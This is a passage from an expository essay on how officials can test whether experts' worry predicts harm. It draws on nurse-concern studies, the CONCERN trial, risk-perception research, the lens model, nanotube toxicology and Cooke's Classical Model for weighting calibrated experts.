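The reviewers offer some protection because they did not know the nurse's score. The researchers also told them that the files included control cases, to discourage them from agreeing automatically. But the reviewers could read the whole medical record, including what happened later, and a patient who ended up in intensive care probably looks sicker in hindsight.

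A better check is an outcome that worry cannot easily cause. A parent's anxiety cannot make a child's blood pressure dangerously low, so the Australian cases in which concern came hours before any abnormal vital sign are stronger evidence than the transfers. Even so, staff may measure a child more often after a parent speaks up, and so find more abnormal readings. Deaths and cardiac arrests would be an even better check, but the Mayo units had only seven resuscitations.

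### A trial of acting on nurses' concern

None of these studies shows that patients do better when hospitals pay more attention to worry. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. Worried nurses check on patients more often and write more comments than hospital rules require. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) point out in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* that other staff rarely read these comments. The CONCERN system uses machine learning to infer nurses' level of worry from their record-keeping patterns, and shows everyone on the patient's team a green, yellow or red icon, updated hourly.

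The researchers randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals to show the icon or carry on as usual. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in April 2025. There were 181 deaths among 33,024 stays with the icon and 265 among 27,869 without it. After adjustment, the hazard of death (the risk at any given moment in hospital) was 35.6% lower with the icon. The difference amounts to one fewer death for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes research for doctors.

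Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose, with a hazard 24.9% higher. The researchers had hoped to reduce them, according to their protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (2021). They now interpret the increase as a sign that patients reached intensive care earlier, when treatment could still help. That is plausible, but transfers are a poor measure, because the same increase would have counted as a failure under the original aim and would have made the nurses look more accurate in a study of worry alone.

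The count of deaths also needs care, because Rossetti and colleagues counted each stay once, under whichever came first: death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, an unplanned transfer or discharge. In both groups these five counts add up exactly to the total number of stays, so a patient who was unexpectedly moved to intensive care and died there a week later would count as a transfer and not as a death. If the icon led staff to send more dying patients to intensive care, the count of deaths would have fallen even if no one was saved. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because after adjusting for group size, the units with the icon had about 58 more transfers than expected and about 133 fewer deaths.

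The trial tests the whole system, including what doctors did when they saw a red icon, so even if the icon saved lives, the trial does not measure how accurate nurses' worry is. Nobody asked the nurses for a score, and nurses in both groups presumably worried about their patients. The groups differed in whether the rest of the team could see a summary of that concern, produced by a model the researchers had trained on earlier deaths, transfers and other emergencies.

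An accurate alert does not always improve outcomes. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), a computer raised alerts for some patients, and 10.4% of them died, compared with 1.2% of the others. Yet telling nurses about the alerts did not reduce deaths or transfers. The nurses may already have known that these patients were very ill. CONCERN instead passed information from nurses to doctors who might not have known.

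### What carries over to a new technology

An official could borrow this method by asking everyone who works closely with a technology to score their worry on a fixed date, before anyone knows the outcome, and keeping the answers of those who are not worried. The Mayo researchers could calculate a false-alarm rate only because they had thousands of forms scored 0. Officials, by contrast, usually hear from researchers who are worried enough to write to them. The official should also ask technicians and operators, who may notice changes that senior scientists never see, and word the question so that the answers vary.

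She would need to choose the outcome carefully as well. Product recalls and bans, like transfers to intensive care, are decisions that worried experts help bring about. If regulators withdraw a chemical on toxicologists' advice, the withdrawal does not show that the toxicologists were right, so injuries are better evidence.

The nurses' likelihood ratios do not apply to expert concern about new technologies, because nurses judge similar patients every day and soon learn what happened. If 5% of new technologies are seriously harmful, researchers would have to score about 1,500 of them to observe as many harmful cases as the Mayo study had transfers. There is also usually no equivalent of the bedside visit, which takes a doctor a few minutes and often shows whether the nurse was right. A 9% chance of serious harm easily justifies that visit, but it may not justify halting a technology for years.

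Engineers could come closer to ward conditions by scoring their worry about a prototype before each test. Prototypes fail often, and the engineers would learn the result the same day. After a few hundred tests, an official would know how well they can predict which prototypes will fail, but not yet whether they can predict what will happen when millions of people use the finished product.

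## Testing whether worry follows the features that cause harm

An engineer who rates her worry before every prototype test may learn to distrust blue casings because the careless supplier that makes them also makes the faulty seals. Her ratings will look accurate until the company changes the casings' colour. To find the problem sooner, an official has to learn which features her worry responds to.

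Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what makes people rate a technology as risky. Their best-known result is weaker evidence in favour of experts than it first appears.

### Thirty activities and technologies

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups of Americans to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power to mountain climbing. The groups were 40 members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organization), 30 students, 25 members of a business and professional club, and 15 people who worked in risk assessment, including a geographer, a lawyer and a biochemist. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others in proportion, so a rating of 200 meant 20 times as risky as that item.

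The psychologists found estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the items and compared them with each group's average ratings. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with deaths, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.62 for the League members, 0.50 for the students and 0.56 for the club members. League members and students ranked nuclear power first, and the experts ranked it 20th. The experts rated X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier than the other groups did.

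All four groups also rated the items on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily. In this and later studies, the characteristics mostly reduced to two dimensions. Risks high in "dread" seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Risks high in "unknown" seem new, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored near the extreme on both. For the League members and students, ratings of dread and lethality, combined with their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted their risk ratings almost perfectly. The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

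Dread includes some features that make a technology more harmful, such as the potential to kill thousands of people at once, so public concern, like expert concern, can be a response to harm. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one. A government study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. Those respondents may have overestimated how many people a disaster would kill, but they were right to treat the number as important.

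### What the critics left standing

*Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. Most of the studies had not checked accuracy. The groups also differed in characteristics such as age, sex and education, which affect risk ratings regardless of expertise. A later Dutch study of the millennium bug had the same problem, since 93% of its computer experts were men, compared with 63% of the public sample.

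The 1979 study compared ratings with deaths, but it had only 15 experts, and none can have been an expert on everything from reactors to mountaineering. The instructions also asked people to rate the risk of dying from each item, which favoured anyone who knew the death statistics. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* points out that researchers usually treat expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, as the "objective" risk and compare people's ratings with it. Professional risk assessors use the same definition at work. The high correlation between the experts' ratings and deaths may therefore show mainly that the experts knew the figures and took the question literally.

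Averaging also makes individuals look more accurate than they were. If each expert's ratings had a correlation of only 0.5 with deaths, and the experts' errors were independent, most of the errors would cancel out and the average of 15 experts would have a correlation of 0.91. But the same cancelling should have helped the 40 League members even more. Their much lower correlation suggests that they were not merely careless, but shared a different idea of risk or the same mistaken beliefs about deaths.

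The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in 2002 that it was an urban legend that experts rate risk by deaths alone. He later surveyed 49 Swedish specialists in gene technology and 469 members of the public for *Gene Technology in the Eyes of the Public and Experts* (2004). The specialists' ratings of the risk to people in general were unrelated to dread and novelty, but their ratings of the risk to themselves were more complex and resembled the public's. Like the public's ratings, the specialists' also varied with whether they thought the technology immoral or an interference with nature. So the early studies may have found no pattern in experts' ratings partly because they left out the characteristics that mattered to experts.

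Sjöberg also objects that the two dimensions explain much less than the early studies implied. They account for about 70% of the variation in average ratings, but only about 20% when analysts use each person's answers. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* attributes the drop about equally to averaging and to a change in the question, from why hazards are rated differently to why people rate the same hazard differently. Dread helps to explain why people fear nuclear power more than bicycles, but is worse at explaining why one person fears nuclear power more than her neighbour does.

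Experts tend to rate risks in their own field lower than the public does, particularly risks they manage. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), Sjöberg says this is the exception and that experts and the public generally give similar ratings. The Times Higher Education article *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* reports that Swedish experts on nuclear waste rated other risks about as highly as the public did, even the risk from radon gas in homes. A later section discusses how employer and discipline affect such ratings.

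Experts who rate the risks in one field lower than the public does may be right, so their lower ratings don't show that their worry is badly targeted. *Radiation risk perception* (2014) provides more informative evidence, because its experts were less worried than the public about nuclear waste and accidents but more worried about medical X-rays and natural radiation. Most people receive nearly all their radiation from X-rays and natural sources, so the experts' worry followed the dose better than the public's did. If the experts had just been less worried about radiation in general, all their ratings would have been lower.

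Two studies avoided some of the earlier weaknesses. In one, *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments of risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) compared insurance underwriters with students. They asked directly how likely people were to die from various causes, so the answers didn't depend on what each person meant by "risk". The underwriters did only slightly better. Both groups put the causes in roughly the right order, but overestimated how likely each one was and underestimated how much more likely some were than others.

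*Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) compared 36 experienced Turkish military helicopter pilots with 28 trainees of the same sex and educational background. Both groups rated 13 incidents, such as power loss and birdstrikes, from 0 to 100. The pilots' ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with how often the incidents had occurred, compared with −0.04 for the trainees. The pilots rightly rated birdstrikes and electrical failures lower than the trainees did, since the records contained neither.

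A correlation of 0.29 is low, but frequency is only part of risk. Among incidents that were equally common, the pilots gave higher ratings to those they thought more likely to injure or kill someone. That is sensible, although nobody checked whether they were right about which incidents were more likely to do so.

Thomson and colleagues also looked for the features behind the ratings. They concluded that pilots attended to the flying task, such as altitude and night flight, while trainees attended to human factors such as stress, but the evidence is weak. With 15 features and 13 incidents, there were 195 possible links in each group, so about ten would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The researchers report 14 for the pilots and 13 for the trainees. They also analysed each incident separately, which shows why one pilot rated power loss higher than another pilot did, but not why a pilot rated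 power loss higher than a birdstrike. An official needs that second explanation to judge whether worry is directed at the right risks.

It still seems that many people mean more by "risk" than expected deaths, and that experts can be better than novices at ranking dangers they have had a chance to learn about. But the studies do not justify assuming that any particular group of experts worries about the features that cause harm. An official can check this with the three tests below.

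### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct test is to change one feature in a written description and see whether the expert's rating changes. An analyst might write two descriptions of a new industrial coating, identical except that the coating breaks down within days in one and lasts for decades in the other. Any difference in the ratings must then come from how long the coating lasts or from chance.

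The procedure has four steps:

- List the features that might cause harm, such as dose, persistence, the number of people exposed, the ability to spread and whether the damage is reversible. Add features that might only alarm people, such as novelty and media attention.
- Write two versions of each feature and combine them into cases. Seven features give 128 combinations, but a balanced set of 16 is enough to estimate the separate effect of each feature.
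- Ask each expert to rate the cases in random order, without saying which features are of interest.
- For each feature, subtract the average rating of the cases with the lower version from the average rating of those with the higher version.

The table shows invented results for two experts who used a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change in the case | Effect on Anna's rating | Effect on Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|
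| Higher dose | +18 | +6 |
| Longer persistence | +15 | +4 |
| More people exposed | +14 | +5 |
| Can spread by itself | +20 | +8 |
| Damage is irreversible | +12 | +5 |
| New, not familiar | +2 | +21 |
| Heavy media coverage | 0 | +16 |

Anna and Ben might both give a high rating to a new, toxic and persistent chemical that is in the news. They would disagree about an equally toxic old chemical that no journalist has noticed, and Ben would miss the danger.

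The analyst must give the new and familiar versions of a product the same amount of safety evidence, because novelty is a reasonable cause for worry if it means that nobody has tested the product. Some features also matter only in combination. A very toxic substance in a sealed container harms nobody, so an expert who adds points for toxicity regardless of exposure has misunderstood the risk. Sixteen cases are too few to separate all such combinations, so the analyst should add cases for the ones she expects to matter.

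Experts may also guess the purpose of the test and suppress their reaction to media coverage. The analyst can avoid this by showing each expert only one version of a case, chosen at random, and comparing the groups. But she then needs many more experts, and she learns only how they respond as a group, not how any one of them does.

Written cases chosen for realism usually differ in too many ways to show which features drive experts' worry. For the *Societal Risk Evaluation Scheme (SRES)*, a panel of experts judged four applications of synthetic biology on criteria that included reversibility and manageability. Their judgments can help an official compare those applications, but four cases are too few to separate the influences of the scheme's eight components.

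This test shows what influences the ratings. Evidence about which features cause harm has to come from other sources, such as toxicology or accident investigations.

### The lens model

The lens model also includes outcomes. The psychologist Egon Brunswik described a judge who has to infer an unseen outcome from cues, as if looking through a lens. His successors expressed this model as an equation in the 1960s.

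Suppose an analyst has records of 200 older chemicals, with their features and the harm they later did. Experts rate the chemicals from the features alone, without knowing the names. For each expert, she then fits two formulas to the same features. One predicts the harm, and the other predicts the expert's ratings. The equation connects them:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the expert's achievement, the correlation between the ratings and the actual harm.
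- Re is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the actual harm and the harm predicted by the first formula.
- Rs is the expert's consistency, the correlation between the actual ratings and those predicted by the second formula.
- G is the match between the two formulas, the correlation between their predictions. It is high when the expert weights the features in much the same way as they predict harm.
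- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert has useful knowledge that the formulas miss, such as a sign not on the list or the effect of two features together.

Suppose two equally consistent experts judge the same chemicals. For both, Re is 0.7, Rs is 0.8 and C is 0, so the last term of the equation is zero. If the first expert's G is 0.9, their achievement is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.50. If the second expert's G is 0.4, their achievement is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.22. The second expert does worse because they attend to the wrong features.

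An analyst who saw only the 0.22 could not tell this. An expert with a G of 0.9 would score about the same if Re were 0.31, meaning that the harm was hard for anyone to predict from those features. Better data might help the expert whose field is unpredictable, while the badly targeted expert needs to change what she looks at. If an expert is well targeted but inconsistent, the formula fitted to her own ratings may predict harm better than she does, just as simple formulas often outdid human judges.

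The analyst can use C to avoid dismissing an expert's knowledge of features missing from the list. If the expert with a G of 0.4 had a C of 0.3, her achievement would rise from 0.22 to 0.35. Like the neonatal nurses who could not at first explain how they knew, she may be using real signs that the analyst should try to identify.

One weakness of the model is that G compares predictions, not the reasons for them. If most of the harmful chemicals on the list were also new, an expert who worried only about novelty could have a high G, just as the engineer did well by distrusting blue casings. The analyst should include old harmful chemicals and new harmless ones, or use the written cases to separate novelty from the feature that causes harm.

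The formulas also need many cases. With 20 chemicals and seven features unrelated to harm, a fitted formula would still appear to explain about 37% of the variation in harm on average. Most new technologies have fewer than 20 known outcomes, so the analyst has to use older technologies and assume that experts judge both in the same way. The next section covers that problem and how to score experts on questions with known answers.

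### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

Analysts who have no outcome data can at least check whether an expert's ratings are consistent. David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed an index for this, based on an idea of the statistician William Cochran. They reasoned that an expert should rate different cases differently and the same case similarly each time. The index divides the variation in ratings between cases by the variation between repeated ratings of the same case.

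Suppose two experts rate three chemicals twice, several weeks apart:

| | Chemical A | Chemical B | Chemical C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 18, 22 | 48, 52 | 78, 82 |
| David | 30, 50 | 40, 60 | 50, 70 |

Carla's average ratings are 20, 50 and 80, which have a variance of 900. Doubling this, because she rated each chemical twice, gives 1,800. The variance within her pairs of ratings is 8, so her index is 1,800 divided by 8, or 225. David's averages are 40, 50 and 60, which have a variance of 100, or 200 when doubled. The variance within his pairs is also 200, so his index is 1, about what someone would score by picking ratings at random.

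David's low score is a good reason to give his ratings little weight, because they are inconsistent. But Carla could score high and still be wrong. If A is actually the most dangerous chemical and C the safest, her order is backwards. Subtracting each of her ratings from 100 would correct the order without changing her index of 225. An expert who rated chemicals by the number of letters in their names would score even higher, because she would give each chemical the same rating every time.

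The index is therefore useful for ruling people out. An analyst might give it first, because it takes little effort, and then use the written cases to find out what the consistent experts respond to. She should disguise the repeated cases, or the experts may remember their earlier answers.

### Nanotubes and grey goo

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). It attracted several different worries before there was much evidence of harm. In 2007, Dietram Scheufele and colleagues compared a survey of 363 American nanoscientists and engineers with one of 1,015 members of the public. The scientists expected more benefits, but more than 30% of them were concerned about new health problems, compared with 20% of the public. They were also somewhat more concerned about pollution. The public worried more about lost privacy, lost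 jobs and an arms race.

An Australian survey published in 2015, *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, found the opposite on health. About 66% of the public thought nanotechnology was a risk to health, compared with 27% of academics. The surveys differed in country, date and wording, so they may not conflict. But neither shows which group's worry was better targeted. The Australian questions were about products, including food, sunscreen and tennis racquets. If a nanomaterial is dangerous because of its shape, or because it escapes into the air, the product's name is a poor guide to the danger.

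Toxicologists had a much more specific concern about carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon. Like asbestos fibres, some nanotubes are thin enough to reach deep into the lungs, too long for the immune system's scavenger cells to swallow, and durable enough to stay there for decades. Toxicologists therefore suspected that long, stiff nanotubes could cause the same diseases as asbestos, and that short or tangled ones would not do so in the same way.

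Craig Poland and colleagues tested this in 2008. They injected long nanotubes, short or tangled nanotubes, long or short asbestos fibres, or compact carbon particles into the abdominal cavities of mice. The lining of this cavity is like the one around the lungs, where asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer. Within a week, the long nanotubes had caused inflammation and small lumps of scar-like tissue, much as long asbestos did. The short and tangled nanotubes caused little or none.

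The experiment tested the material in the same way that the written cases test an expert, by changing the suspected feature and checking whether the result changed. It was a small pilot study, and the nanotubes came from different sources, so they differed in more than length. In 2012, Anja Schinwald and colleagues controlled length better by putting silver wires of several set lengths into the space around the lungs of mice. They found that inflammation began at a length of about 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

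Poland and colleagues also did not show that nanotubes cause cancer, or that anyone would inhale enough to be harmed. Some of that evidence came later. In 2014, the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one long, stiff type, called MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans, and found too little evidence to classify the others. In a two-year study published in 2016, rats that inhaled MWCNT-7 developed lung cancer but not mesothelioma. In 2017, other researchers reported mesothelioma in some mice after placing long nanotubes directly into the chest cavity. In 2022, the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee recommended treating a group of carbon tubes as presumed human carcinogens. It defined the group partly by size, with a minimum length of 5 micrometres.

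The concern about nanotubes was well targeted, because length did prove important. But it was less complete than the comparison with asbestos suggested, because other kinds of nanotubes can also inflame or scar the lungs of animals. In 2013, the American workplace health institute NIOSH recommended one exposure limit for all carbon nanotubes. The accuracy of the concern is still uncertain, because asbestos cancers usually take decades to appear and the number of cases from nanotubes will depend on how much dust workers breathe. A nanotube fixed in the resin of a tennis racquet is much less likely to reach anyone's lungs than one floating in the air of a factory.

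The "grey goo" worry came from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which described molecule-sized machines that could copy themselves from ordinary matter and might consume all living things if they escaped control. This worry is also about a specific feature, unlimited self-copying, which could make a machine extremely dangerous. But no nanomaterial on sale could copy itself, so no experiment could compare materials with and without the feature. In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that manufacturers would not need self-copying machines that could escape control.

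Worry about grey goo gave an official no reason to treat one existing nanomaterial as more dangerous than another. With the asbestos comparison, she knew to look for long, durable fibres in the air, and manufacturers could respond by making shorter or tangled nanotubes, or by keeping the dust away from workers.

She could use written cases to find out which kind of worry an expert has. The cases would vary the length of the particles, whether they can become airborne, whether they can copy themselves, and whether the label includes the word "nano". An expert thinking of asbestos should react to length and airborne dust, while one thinking of grey goo should react only to self-copying. If the word "nano" alone raises an expert's rating of a sunscreen, the expert is reacting to the name. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index would not reveal this mistake, because someone who always rated "nano"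 products near 80 and everything else near 20 would score very well.

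## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

An analyst has to compare a consistent expert's answers with the truth to find out whether she is also right. Nobody yet knows how much harm a new technology will do, but every field has thousands of smaller facts that its experts don't know by heart and an analyst can look up. An expert's guesses about these facts are evidence of how well she judges what she doesn't know.

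The Classical Model turns such guesses into weights. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed it in the late 1980s and named it after classical hypothesis testing, on which its main score is based. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists its uses, including nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

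### From answers to weights

The analyst asks the experts two sets of questions. The first set contains the questions of interest, which nobody can yet answer. The second contains calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts do not. Each expert answers every question with three values, which she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true value. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

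The calibration score tests whether the true values fall in those ranges about as often as they should. If N is the number of calibration questions, p_k the probability of range k, and s_k the share of true values that fell in it, the analyst calculates

T = 2N · Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k)

T is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the chance that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as T. This p-value is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

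Suppose Ella answers ten questions about battery tests, such as what percentage of cells overheated in each. Two true values fall below her 5% value, three between that and her median, three between her median and her 95% value, and two above it. Her shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The sum is 0.4 × ln(4) + 0.6 × ln(0.667), or about 0.311, and T is 20 times that, or about 6.2. Her calibration score is about 0.10. Four true values fall outside her 90% ranges, and she should have expected about one.

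An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question it is

I = Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k)

where r_k is the share of the whole scale that range k takes up. For a percentage, the scale is 0 to 100. For other quantities, it runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, including the true value if the analyst knows it, with an extra 10% at each end. If Ella's typical answer is 30, 50 and 70, her information score is 0.55.

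Frank is much surer of himself and typically answers 45, 50 and 55, which gives him an information score of 1.76. But three true values fall below his ranges and four fall above them. His T is 21.1 and his calibration score is about 0.0001. Grace gives wide ranges that contain eight of the ten true values.

The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores and divides by the panel's total to get the weights:

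| | Typical answer | True values in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 15, 50, 85 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.096 | 63% |
| Ella | 30, 50, 70 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.056 | 37% |
| Frank | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 1, 4 | 0.0001 | 1.76 | 0.0002 | 0.1% |

Calibration affects the product more than information does because it varies far more, often by a factor of thousands within one panel. The model also gives no weight to any expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. The analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, scores the resulting pool as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the pool the highest product. Any cut-off between Frank's score and Ella's would drop Frank.

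The pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions, F(x) = Σ w_i F_i(x). Suppose the question of interest is what percentage of cells in a new design will overheat, and the three experts give their typical answers. The model spreads each expert's probability evenly within each range, so the chance that more than 60% of cells overheat is 37% for Grace, 28% for Ella and 4% for Frank. The pooled chance is 34%, compared with 23% if all three had equal weight.

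Averaging the experts' values instead of their distributions is a mistake. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts think is almost impossible.

### How much a score means

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise against reading much into differences between scores above about 0.05. With ten questions, nobody can score more than 0.83, because 5% of ten true values is not a whole number. The chi-square curve is also a rough approximation for so few questions. It puts the chance of a result as bad as Ella's at 10%, but counting every possible outcome gives about 6%.

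An expert's score depends heavily on the number of questions. If Ella had answered 20 and the true values had fallen in the same proportions, her score would have been 0.006. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, calculated that an expert with this kind of overconfidence, whose 90% ranges contain only 60% of true values, would by luck outscore a perfectly calibrated one 24% of the time on five questions and 14% of the time on ten. He suggests using about 20 questions to tell the two apart reliably.

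Most real experts do worse than Ella. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the studies that Cooke and colleagues collected had calibration scores below 0.05. This is a strong reason not to take even an eminent expert's stated range at face value.

### Whether the weights improve the answers

The best test would be to compare the pooled distributions with the answers to the questions of interest, but those answers are seldom known in time. Researchers instead hold back some of the calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues did this for 49 studies conducted after 2006, with a total of 580 calibration questions. They calculated weights from about 80% of each study's calibration questions, scored the pooled distributions on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split, of which there are 45 in a study with ten questions.

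The performance-weighted pool scored higher than the equally weighted pool on the product of calibration and information in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would happen about twice in ten million tries. But performance weights had a lower average calibration score (0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights), so their whole advantage came from narrower distributions. In an earlier review of 33 of these studies, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke found that performance weights roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to a 90% range about half as wide.

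A narrower range with only slightly worse calibration helps an engineer a lot in deciding how high to build a flood wall. It may not help an official who wants to know whether a disaster is possible, or may even hurt by leaving out high values that only one worried expert thought possible.

Performance weights add less to single best estimates. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The average of their medians was 533, but the medians of the performance-weighted and equally weighted pools were both close to the true number, 200. Across all the studies, errors from averaging the experts' medians were typically 65% larger than those from the performance-weighted pool and 46% larger than those from the equally weighted pool. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and pooling the resulting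 distributions, which requires no calibration questions. The comparison also favoured performance weights, because they were tested on the same questions used to set them.

Earlier tests gave mixed results. Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, removed one question at a time from 14 studies and predicted it with weights based on the others. Performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke reply that this method is unfair to performance weights because removing a question tends to raise the weight of whoever answered it badly. In their coin-toss example, one expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their pooled forecast is 50%. But if an analyst removes one tail, the first expert appears four times as credible as the second, and the pooled forecast gives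 the removed tail only a 32% chance.

The bias is real and justifies holding back several questions at once. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both reviews, but the data are public, so sceptics can repeat the analysis.

### Reshuffling the answers

Weighting experts by past scores makes sense only if the scores reflect lasting differences between experts. Cooke and colleagues tested this by reshuffling the answers within each panel. Each reshuffled expert gets the first answer from one panel member, the second from another, and so on, with every original answer used once across the reshuffled panel. If good scores were luck, the real panels' scores would look like those of the reshuffled panels.

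Frank and Grace show how reshuffling answers between experts should affect scores if skill is real. Their own calibration scores average 0.41. If their answers were reshuffled evenly, one new expert would have 2, 3, 3 and 2 true values in the four ranges, and the other would have 2, 3, 2 and 3. The new experts' scores would average only 0.06, because Frank's bad answers would lead both to score poorly.

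The researchers reshuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. In 20 panels, the real average score was higher than in 95% of the reshuffled versions, whereas luck alone would have produced two or three such panels. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

Experts who did well on some questions tended to do well on others in the same session. The test does not show whether the differences between experts would last for years or what caused them. An expert who slept badly would do worse on all ten questions, as would one with a single mistaken belief that affected every answer.

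### What the critics say

Critics point out that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, because an expert can raise her expected score by misstating her beliefs. With ten questions, she could deliberately give one absurdly high answer, one absurdly low one, and very wide ranges for the other eight. If her medians were sound, her calibration score would average about 0.63, compared with 0.44 for an honest and perfectly calibrated expert, though the wide ranges would lower her information score.

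Supporters reply that, with the cut-off, experts do best by answering honestly as the number of questions grows. Cooke also argues that adding up a proper score question by question can reward the wrong person. He imagines two forecasters who each give rain probabilities from 5% to 95% over 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it always rains when she says 55% or more and never when she says 45% or less. She is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17.

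This example is weaker evidence against the Brier score than Cooke suggests, because the second forecaster perfectly distinguishes events that happen from those that don't. The choice of score should depend on whether the analyst intends to use experts' figures unchanged or correct them first. The Classical Model suits analysts who use the figures unchanged.

A second complaint is that the weights depend on which questions the analyst chooses. A European and American study of how radioactive material spreads through the air used 23 calibration questions. Depending on which single question was removed, one expert's weight could range from 41% to 100%, and another's from zero to 59%. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general, not any particular set of weights. The analyst can at least repeat the calculation, leaving out one question at a time, and report how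 much the pooled answer changes. If it changes a lot, she should not present the weights as a measure of who is right.

Equal weighting avoids this trouble and is much simpler, because the analyst does not have to find calibration questions or tell an expert that his weight is zero. It is also the safer choice when the whole panel scores badly. In a fistula study that Cooke describes, all eight experts did poorly, and performance weights he set from only one or two questions beat equal weights in just 21 of 55 tries. Hanea and Nane likewise recommend equal weights when every calibration score is extremely low. If at least one expert scores well, the evidence favours performance weights.

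### Questions that share a cause

The formula for the calibration score assumes that the questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows what happens when they are not. Suppose an analyst asks an expert how many terrorist attacks took place in each of eight regions in 2016. If attacks surged worldwide that year, most of the true values could fall above the expert's 95% values. The formula would count each of these as a separate miss, even though they all came from one mistake or one piece of bad luck.

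Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts and counted how many scored below 0.05. The share should be about 5%, but with strongly related questions it was 14% for ten questions, 39% for 30 and 68% for 100. It rose with the number of questions because the formula counted each one as independent evidence.

The correction replaces the number of questions, N, with an effective number, N/δ, where the design effect δ is 1 for independent questions and larger for related ones. If Ella's ten questions counted as only six independent ones, her T would fall from 6.2 to 3.7 and her score would rise from 0.10 to 0.29. Frank's score would rise from 0.0001 to 0.005, so he would still look badly calibrated.

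The effective number of questions also has a ceiling. If experts' errors on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least ρ, the effective number stays below 3.684/ρ. At a correlation of 0.25, 20 questions count as at most nine independent ones, 100 count as at most 13, and no number counts as more than about 15. An analyst who has reached that point needs questions on which experts' errors are less correlated.

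Calleo also reanalysed 45 published studies. Three-quarters of the experts had scores below 0.05, but if δ were 2, about half would. In three studies that repeated questions across regions and periods, the 18 to 21 questions gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Even with the correction, the panels as a whole still scored poorly. In the study of political violence, all 15 experts scored below 0.001 before the correction, and only one came near 0.05 after it.

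These estimates are uncertain because the experts all faced the same true values. If most of those values are higher than an expert expected, the data cannot fully separate her own bias from a surprise shared by all the experts. The correction also did not improve the pooled forecasts in Calleo's simulations. The original formula penalized every expert too much, but it penalized poor experts the most.

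The simulations give a separate reason to doubt the cut-off. Performance weights reduced forecasting error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights when no cut-off was used, but by little or nothing when it was, because nearly all the weight then went to one or two experts. Supporters rely on the cut-off to answer the complaint about proper scoring, however, so an analyst should calculate the weights both ways.

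### Choosing questions for a new technology

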